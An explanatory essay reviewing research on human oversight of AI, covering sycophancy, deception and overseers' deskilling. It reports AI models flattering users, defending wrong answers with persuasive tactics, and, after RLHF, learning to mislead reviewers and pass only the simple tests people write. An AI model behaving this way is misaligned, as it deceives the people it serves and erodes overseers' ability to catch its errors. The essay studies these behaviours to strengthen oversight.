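*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If the overseer is mistaken, a sycophantic answer repeats the mistake, so nothing looks wrong to them. *Deception* is giving people a false belief because misleading them helps the AI reach a goal, or because doing so earned it approval in training. It doesn't require a conscious intention to lie. Unlike an ordinary bug, which can turn up anywhere, a deceptive output will probably look fine in the first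 place the overseer checks, because its function is to pass that check.

### When the AI agrees

Suppose the programmer has noticed the missing cent and writes to the assistant, "This is only a display problem, isn't it?" The assistant answers, "Exactly, good instinct! The stored amounts are correct, so the code is ready." In a new conversation she asks, "Why do these instalments add up to 99.99?" It replies that the function rounds each instalment down and drops the remainder. The assistant could find the bug, but in the first conversation it agreed with the answer she suggested.

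*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of sycophancy. Someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", will probably get the answer yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

How much an AI's agreement is worth depends on how often it also agrees with people who are wrong:

$$\text{odds of being right, after it agrees} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{AI agrees} \mid \text{person right})}{P(\text{AI agrees} \mid \text{person wrong})}$$

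Suppose a programmer is 70% sure of her explanation, and two AI assistants would give her the same cheerful agreement. If the first agrees with 90% of people's correct beliefs and 20% of their wrong ones, its agreement should make her 91% sure. If the second agrees with 95% of the correct beliefs and 85% of the wrong ones, its agreement alone should make her only 72% sure.

An AI can also be sycophantic about a person's behaviour, where there may be no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

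### Whether people notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) watched 24 students who were new to machine learning try to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program. One confirmed any mistaken idea a student had about the problem, while the other corrected it.

With the sycophantic chatbot, students spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other, and they wrote worse programs. But they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews afterwards, only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed something else, such as the formatting, and 12 noticed nothing.

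Nobody had asked the students to look for sycophancy, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may exaggerate its effect. I worry less about the size of the effect than about how students explained it.

Some who did notice a difference blamed their own prompting. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open-ended enough. Someone who concludes this will try to write better prompts but keep trusting the chatbot's agreement.

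People also tend to prefer sycophantic AI. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, such comments were about as common for the sycophantic chatbot as for the other one.

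The other chatbot was instructed to disapprove, so part of the one-point gap may come from people whom it talked into feeling guilty. Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, either. Two companion experiments avoid this second problem by using invented dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In those experiments, sycophantic replies moved people by 1.5 to 2 points in the wrong direction.

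People can distrust a chatbot for disagreeing with them when a sycophantic one deserves more suspicion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. One of Bo's students rejected a correct diagnosis from the chatbot that corrected mistakes, and later rated that chatbot as unreliable because of the diagnosis.

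Sycophancy doesn't always make decisions worse. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI's advice flattered them and favoured their initial leanings, but on average moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Even a flattering adviser may mention something the person hadn't considered, which can matter more than the flattery.

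### Warnings and lessons

An obvious remedy is to warn people that the AI may be flattering them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, where 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three labels above the chat throughout the conversation. The table shows how each label changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations.

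| Label | Trust in the chatbot's integrity | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | no clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit labels made people trust the chatbot less, but none of the changes in the last two columns is statistically significant. The explicit labels may still have helped a little, because their confidence intervals include a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth finding. They also cite a 2026 study of political discussions in which labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes.

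Vicente and Matute's students could check the AI's advice on the screen. Somebody in the middle of a quarrel can't, because both they and the chatbot have only their side of the story. The label gives them reason to doubt the chatbot's judgement but doesn't provide a better one.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites research in which some users became sceptical when they detected sycophancy, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. It also describes two men who became absorbed in delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic but continued anyway.

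The paper's mathematical model suggests that a sycophantic chatbot can make a perfectly rational user more likely to end up in a delusion, even if the user knows exactly how it chooses its replies. Discounting every reply doesn't fully protect the user, because the chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, and someone who knows that it is selective still doesn't know what it left out. In the experiments on political topics, a one-sided choice of facts also made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

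Teaching people what to do about sycophancy might work better than warning them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by usefulness for surviving an emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one. They did this for two scenarios before the training and two after. In the training, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a video of general prompting advice, while the other 32 watched one that taught them to look out for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence.

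The advice on sycophancy did not make people's final rankings more accurate. GPT-4o kept recommending as many of their wrongly chosen items as before, relative to the other group. But its odds of putting a wrong item in the same position as the participant fell by about three quarters. This drop may be partly chance, because GPT-4o's rankings had matched this group's more closely than the other group's before the training, and unusually high scores tend to fall on their own.

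The trial can't show whether learning about sycophancy helps, since both groups had heard of it. Koyuturk and colleagues also haven't yet analysed who used the recommended techniques. People may have forgotten them, or used them without benefit.

### Asking without giving the answer away

At least one of those techniques does change what an AI says. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of messages to language models and found much less sycophancy in response to questions than to statements. Sycophancy rose with the certainty a message expressed and was higher when the message stated a view in the first person. "How does this function handle rounding?" is therefore a much better way to ask about rounding than "I'm convinced the rounding is fine", which is a confident first-person statement.

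The experiments tested models, so they don't show that people can learn to write this way under time pressure, but people may not have to. Dubois and colleagues also had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic. An employer could build that step into the software, and it would work even for reviewers who have forgotten the course.

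A reviewer can also put the opposite case to the assistant. The programmer could ask in one conversation why the missing cent is harmless and in another why it is a serious bug. This tests whether the two probabilities in the formula are about the same. If the assistant argues for both views with equal conviction, its agreement is not evidence for either, and she can learn this without knowing the answer herself. If it defends the same view both times, that is some evidence for that view, though it could be making the same mistake twice.

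Many users have come up with similar tests. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit posts and comments about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Some users compared its answers with those of other systems, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. Others pretended to be somebody else. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. This is a planted error in reverse, since the person makes the mistake and the AI has to catch it. Noshin and colleagues recorded what users do but did not measure whether it makes them better at catching errors.

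Bo's students described habits of their own. Two always asked for alternatives or for the drawbacks of their ideas. Some described repeatedly asking "are you sure?", to little effect. One said wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't spot it during the experiment.

An exercise on sycophancy would have to start with a trainee who believes something false. A trainer could give programmers a plausible but wrong explanation for a bug, let them discuss it with an assistant that agrees, and record how many test the explanation before accepting it. The trainer would also need to give other programmers a correct explanation, so that the exercise doesn't just reward people for distrusting agreement. None of these studies tried such an exercise.

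### Challenging the AI in the conversation

Asking "are you sure?" can also fail in the opposite way, when the AI defends its mistake. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes an analysis by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of how GPT-4 responded when 72 BCG consultants questioned its work on the Kleding case. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which is also the number who used GPT-4 on the case. The 72 are probably the consultants in that group who tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it.

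GPT-4 first responded to doubts with more figures supporting its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of tactics, including displays of careful calculation and talk of what "we" had found.

A sycophantic system can still argue back. GPT-4 could tell a consultant that their assessment was correct and still recommend the same brand. For an overseer, an AI that always gives in to a challenge has the same defect as one that never does, because neither one's response depends on whether the original answer was right.

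Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the analysis used a 2023 model and that the case may not have a correct answer. The first objection is fair, because newer models may respond to challenges quite differently. The second is weaker, because most consultants who worked without AI chose the brand that the case's designers considered right. Downes also remarks that a student might defend their work in much the same way. An AI whose answer was correct might too. The larger gap in the evidence is that the transcripts can't show whether GPT-4 defends correct answers any differently, because it was wrong about this case from the start.

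The researchers recommend training employees to recognise persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. If right answers come with the same figures and apologies as wrong ones, recognising the tactics will only make people more suspicious of both. Checking outside the chat is better advice, since the interview notes about Kleding's brands stay the same however often someone asks about them. The analysis tested neither kind of training.

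### How well people detect lies

Research on deception between people is much older. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.2. They also leaned slightly towards believing what they heard.

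*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested two explanations researchers have offered for why people miss lies. People may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few reliable signs to find. Training in what to look for can fix the first problem but not the second. One of people's strongest beliefs about liars is that they seem incompetent, which is a poor guide to judging a chatbot because it is fluent whether it is right or wrong.

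Training people to detect deception helps somewhat. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies and found an average gain of a third of a standard deviation, which puts the typical trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported results for lies and truths separately, trained people recognised more lies and were no worse at recognising truths. This suggests that they had become better at telling the two apart. Most players of the *Bad News* game did not improve in this way.

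*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* reports that courses in detecting deception had larger effects when they covered the content of what people say than when they covered body language or were based on feedback. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a course on fleeting facial expressions with 90 people, some of whom got a sham course or no course. The real course did not improve their judgements of videos of people lying or telling the truth.

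### What carries over to AI

Courses on body language have done little to help people detect lies, so overseers lose little by not having a face to read when they judge an AI. The useful part of the training, on the content of statements, may not carry over well to AI. Human liars have to invent details and remember them, so a thin or inconsistent story can give them away, but a language model can produce as much detail for a false answer as for a true one. The meta-analyses cover only human liars, and nobody should assume that a gain of a third of a standard deviation would hold for AI.

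Overseers have some advantages over the people in those experiments, who usually had to judge a statement by itself. A programmer can ask an AI the same question 20 times. She can also ask it in separate conversations and compare the answers, provided that the system doesn't carry memories from one to the next. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent people, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

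The greatest advantage is that much of an AI's work leaves records. If the assistant reports that it ran the tests on uneven amounts, the programmer can check the log instead of judging whether the report sounds honest, which people do barely better than chance. This only works if the assistant can't edit the log and the programmer knows what a proper test run looks like. A course could give trainees a set of AI reports, some of them false, and teach them which record would show whether each one is true. This method should work equally well for honest mistakes.

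There is little evidence on whether training helps people recognise a deceptive AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a briefing and found no clear effect. An AI assistant may not help either, since its arguments often led people to the wrong answer in Shi and colleagues' deception tasks.

### Models that learn what people approve

A model can learn to mislead people without being told to. Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If raters approve an answer that is wrong but looks right, the model learns to produce more answers like it.

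Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

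The training hardly made the models more accurate, but it made their errors harder to catch. On the passages, people recognised 59% of the wrong answers before the training and 35% after it. With a second version of the training, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the share fell from 53% to 30%. On the programs, it fell by 18 percentage points. People were also more often confident that a wrong output was right.

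The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Many also passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass those and often failed the rest. An assistant trained this way could easily write a function that correctly splits 90 euros into three monthly instalments but fails for 100.

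These models were small, the reviewers had little time, and a reward for passing two tests is cruder than what a leading developer would use. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model, so the size of the effect today is unknown. But the mechanism also operates outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was excessively sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

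Wen's results suggest a problem with teaching every reviewer the same three checks. If the reviewers' verdicts later help to train the model, it may learn to pass those checks. The course would then look less effective each year, even if reviewers remembered all of it. Employers can limit this by teaching reviewers to devise new tests for each output, and by keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of the training data. For example, the programmer might pick her amounts at random, so that no assistant can learn in advance which ones she will try.

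## Whether oversight skill declines as people use AI more

The programmer can think of amounts that might break the instalment function because she has written and fixed a lot of code. If an assistant writes most of the shop's code, she gets less of that practice, and a colleague who joined this year may get hardly any. Supervising an AI takes the same skills that people may lose by leaving the work to it, which Anthropic (2025) calls the "paradox of supervision" in a report on a survey of its own engineers and researchers.

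Warnings that AI use erodes oversight skill often mix up three claims. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill to check its work. Experts may lose a skill they once had (*deskilling*). And people who use AI may become worse at judging what it can do and how much they themselves understand. Any of these could be true without the others. The evidence is fairly good for learners, at least over periods of about an hour, but conflicting for experts.

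### Learning a job with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds on a timer while other functions run. Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, could see their code and would write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes and was supposed to finish as fast as possible.

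Afterwards, the participants took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in Trio code, understand what code did, and explain the ideas behind the package. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. They consider debugging crucial for overseers, who have to notice that an AI's code is wrong and work out why.

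Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, although four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second program.

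The gap probably arose because the programmers without AI made more mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI users. Some were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio concepts that the quiz covered, such as the need to tell the program to wait for a function's result. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by fixing errors on their own, though they didn't test this by varying the number of errors.

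Some programmers who used AI learned as much as those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the programmer did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
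| Kept asking it to fix or confirm the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three rows did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. But they chose how to work, and someone who asks about concepts may be a more curious programmer. The groups are also very small. The table is better evidence that time on a task is not enough to learn from it, since the slowest group learned least. Likewise, people who retyped the AI's code scored no better than people who pasted it.

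*AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in Turkish secondary schools in which pupils practised maths with an AI tutor. Pupils whose tutor gave answers did much better during practice, but then did worse on an exam without the tutor than pupils who had never used it. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead did not do worse on the exam. The software determined what help pupils got, so the experiment avoids the problem of people choosing how to use the AI.

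Both experiments suggest that AI hinders learning when it does the part of the work that people would have learned from. How much this matters over a career is less clear. Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after an hour-long session, and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. Someone who used Trio every day might catch up within weeks. More than half of the participants had also been coding for at least seven years, so they were learning a new tool rather than learning to program. A beginner who leaves everything to an AI could miss much more.

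The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study is also out of date. Programmers in 2026 often use agents that write, run and correct code with little input. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because some participants seemed to learn while thinking about what to ask.

### Experts who find less without AI

Research on experts has focused on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

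*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In roughly the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations without AI (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

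The patients also changed between the two periods, so the drop doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were a little younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

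Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. A doctor who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. Yet in a review of 44 trials cited by Zhou, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their results with it should have been better than before. A change in patients would explain why detection was low both with and without AI, as would a general loss of attention among the doctors.

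Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it has already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group. This is possible, but as Zhou notes, it depends on whether those doctors had been using AI.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when working without AI. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of knowledge, and it might wear off quickly.

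A Norwegian trial is consistent with this. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
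|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors did detectably better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in Poland, 0.69, is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely, at least among these doctors.

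Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any decline in skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also had little reason to start depending on AI, since it made no clear difference to what they found. Losing access to a more helpful tool might do more harm.

The result for the inexperienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they should have improved with practice. AI might have held them back without making them worse than before. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study that Pedersen and colleagues describe has a similar problem. Detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and the best doctors improved, but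 nobody knows how much the doctors would have improved without AI.

Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal that doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which Sánchez's review doesn't cover, makes a lasting loss seem even less likely.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. Trattner recounts that in 2013 American regulators urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had weakened this skill. But flying by hand involves several skills, which may decline at different rates.

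*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

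Recognising a failed instrument is the part of flying most like overseeing AI. If programmers' skills decline in the same way, a reviewer who has left most of her coding to an assistant for a year might still write code fluently but be slower to work out why a program is wrong. She could easily take her fluency as a sign that she had lost no skill. But Casner and colleagues didn't know how well the pilots had done these tasks earlier in their careers, so some of the weaknesses may always have been there.

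### Judging what an AI can do

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports that consultants at BCG who used AI in a 2024 experiment came away with a worse idea of its limits. The researchers had expected the consultants to get a better one.

Wiles and colleagues had consultants do data science tasks well outside their usual work. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. Half, chosen at random, got GPT-4 and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The others learned to use Google and websites where programmers answer questions. GPT-4 alone would have got every task wrong. Still, among the 487 consultants who finished, those with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in building a predictive model.

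Before and after the tasks, everyone estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. The two groups gave similar estimates beforehand. Afterwards, the GPT-4 users were 5 to 10 percentage points more optimistic about all four questions that GPT-4 couldn't answer, including one about finding the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. On two of the three questions that GPT-4 could answer, the groups' estimates were about the same. So the users had become worse at telling what GPT-4 could do from what it couldn't, rather than simply more trusting overall.

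The overconfidence that BCG suspected after its earlier half-hour course may have a similar cause, but neither experiment separates the effect of the training from the effect of using GPT-4. The questions also had little to do with data science, so the consultants might have learned where GPT-4 goes wrong in cleaning a dataset without learning anything about how it handles noughts and crosses.

The experiment also does not show that overconfident users miss more errors. As part of the statistics task, the consultants had to say what was wrong with faulty AI output, such as a flawed plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. The group with GPT-4 did much better on the task as a whole, and people who had overrated GPT-4 beforehand gained almost as much from it as everyone else. For someone who knows little statistics, having an AI to ask may help more than a realistic view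 of its limits.

That help ended when the consultants stopped using GPT-4. On five technical questions that they had to answer without it, those who had used it did no better or worse than the others, whereas the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did worse. Possibly neither group of consultants learned very much from a few hours with an unfamiliar subject.

People may judge their own learning better than they judge the AI. Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less than the other group, and they had in fact learned less. Some wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio works, and one mentioned feeling "lazy". An employer could therefore ask reviewers which parts of their work they no longer understand. Relying on the answers alone would be unwise, because experts whose skill fades over several years have no other group to compare themselves with.

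### Whether catch rates fall too

None of these studies shows that people catch fewer AI errors the more they use AI. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and repeatedly measure how well they work with AI and how well they catch its errors. Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge after an hour, the endoscopy studies measured what doctors found without AI, and Wiles and colleagues asked for predictions.

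How skilled someone is without AI can be a poor guide to how many AI errors they catch. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They could find most of these cancers on their own, but they used that skill less when the AI had marked nothing.

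It helps to split the catch rate into two parts:

$$\text{catch rate} = P(\text{checks} \mid \text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{recognises the error} \mid \text{checks})$$

Complacency lowers the first part, and loss of skill lowers the second. But experience could raise either, because people who work with an AI for a long time may learn where it tends to fail and what its mistakes look like. This is the best reason to think oversight might improve with use.

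Suppose a new reviewer checks every output and recognises 60% of the errors. A year later she checks only 40% of the outputs, but she has learned where to look, so these contain 80% of the errors. She also now recognises 75% of the errors in the outputs she checks. She therefore still catches 60% of all errors (0.8 × 0.75), with less than half the work.

Then the developer releases a new model that makes different mistakes. Her checks now cover only 40% of the errors, which cuts her catch rate to 30%. If she has also written so little code lately that she recognises only half of the errors her checks cover, the rate falls to 20%. Programming skill is useful with any model, but knowledge of one model's weaknesses can hide a loss of that skill until the model changes.

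People also learn from an AI's failures only if they find out about them. The Berlin students who fell for an error learned from it because somebody told them or the fault became obvious. The BCG consultants spent up to three hours with a model that couldn't do their tasks alone, but Wiles and colleagues describe no feedback that would have shown the consultants where it had misled them. That could be why they ended up overrating it.

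Without such feedback, a person can get used to trusting an AI. One engineer in Anthropic's survey compared this to Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes and now use even for their daily commute, trusting that the app has considered all the options. This is sensible for a commute, where a bad route wastes ten minutes. But someone who had stopped checking Claude's work would have used a dangerous solution that a security engineer described in the same survey. It looked very clever, and only an experienced person would have recognised the danger.

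According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving everything to watching for problems, as a good supervisor might, or they may have been letting more errors through. The usage records can't settle this because they don't include the errors nobody noticed.

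A proper test would randomly assign new reviewers either to do most of their work with AI or to do a fixed share of it alone. Every few months, both groups would complete a task with AI, review a mixture of correct outputs and seeded errors, and solve some problems unaided. If the group that mostly used AI got faster but its catch rate fell at the same false alarm rate, the worry would be justified. Which part of the catch rate had fallen would also matter.

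### Why rare errors may need more skill

If AI keeps improving, overseers will have to step in less often, but they may need more skill when they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about operators in automated industrial plants and cockpits in her essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to take over mainly when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than the routine work did, and they no longer get the practice that the routine work gave them.

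Customer service is a mild example. IKEA's chatbot handles nearly three-quarters of the customers who use it, according to Trattner, and the staff take the calls it couldn't resolve. New employees therefore start with the hard calls, without the practice on thousands of easy ones that employees had before the chatbot.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation to supervise an automated system has skills from before it was introduced that later generations can't be expected to have. This makes the research on learners more worrying than the research on experts. The Polish and Norwegian doctors learned to find adenomas before they had AI, so even a long study of them would be weak evidence about doctors who have always had it. Similarly, a senior engineer at Anthropic said in the survey that they can judge Claude's code because they spent years writing code "the hard way", and that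 they would worry more if they were early in their career.

But AI also fails at tasks that people find easy. In September 2023, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. In fact, a photographer had taken pictures of him as a Viking, and the AI had misunderstood one word. A reviewer could catch that mistake without any rare skill by reading both the summary and the article. Bainbridge's argument applies to errors that a reviewer can find only by doing some difficult work, such as GPT-4's choice of brand in the Kleding case. As models improve, the errors that are easy to catch will probably disappear first, which would leave a larger share of hard ones.

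Some engineers at Anthropic think the skills they are losing no longer matter. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but said the skills would come back if needed. Others compared AI with earlier programming languages that took over low-level work such as managing a computer's memory. Most programmers forgot how to do that work without serious harm to software.

The comparison with memory management holds for some skills. A reviewer doesn't need to remember how to format a chart in Python to oversee an AI. However, programmers can forget about memory because software manages it predictably, and they seldom have to check it. An AI writes a new function each time and sometimes gets it wrong, so they have to check its work. The engineer who expects the skills to come back may be right, but a reviewer needs them when an error appears, and may not know that one has appeared.

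### Keeping the skill

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. One Anthropic engineer occasionally does a task without Claude to maintain their skills, even when Claude could easily do it. If someone gets 50% more done with AI, as Anthropic's staff roughly estimated for themselves, working without it for half a day a week reduces their total output by only about 3%.

There is little evidence that practicing without AI preserves people's skills, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. In the second period, the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more unaided practice than any employer is likely to schedule. Detection still dropped, so either the practice didn't protect their skills or something other than AI probably caused the drop.

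Practice may help more with feedback, which a doctor who misses an adenoma normally doesn't get. An employer could provide this by having people practise on old cases with known answers. A programmer could look, without help, for faults in code that once caused problems at her company, then read what her colleagues eventually found. Casner's results also suggest practising the thinking and not just the routine. The programmer should therefore practise explaining why a program fails, because retyping an ordinary function wouldn't exercise the skill she needs.

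Some people will use AI even when told not to. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In a second pilot with stricter instructions, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could record participants' screens. An employer who doesn't want to monitor people that closely has to convince them that practicing without AI benefits them, and give them time to do it.

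People who are still learning may not have to give up AI. The tutor that gave hints did no harm, and Shen and Tamkin's best results came from people who asked for explanations. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned more about nutrition when the AI explained something and left the decision to them. ChatGPT and Claude Code both offer modes meant for learning, and a company could ask new programmers to use one for their first months. Their work would be slower, which is hard to accept when a deadline is close.

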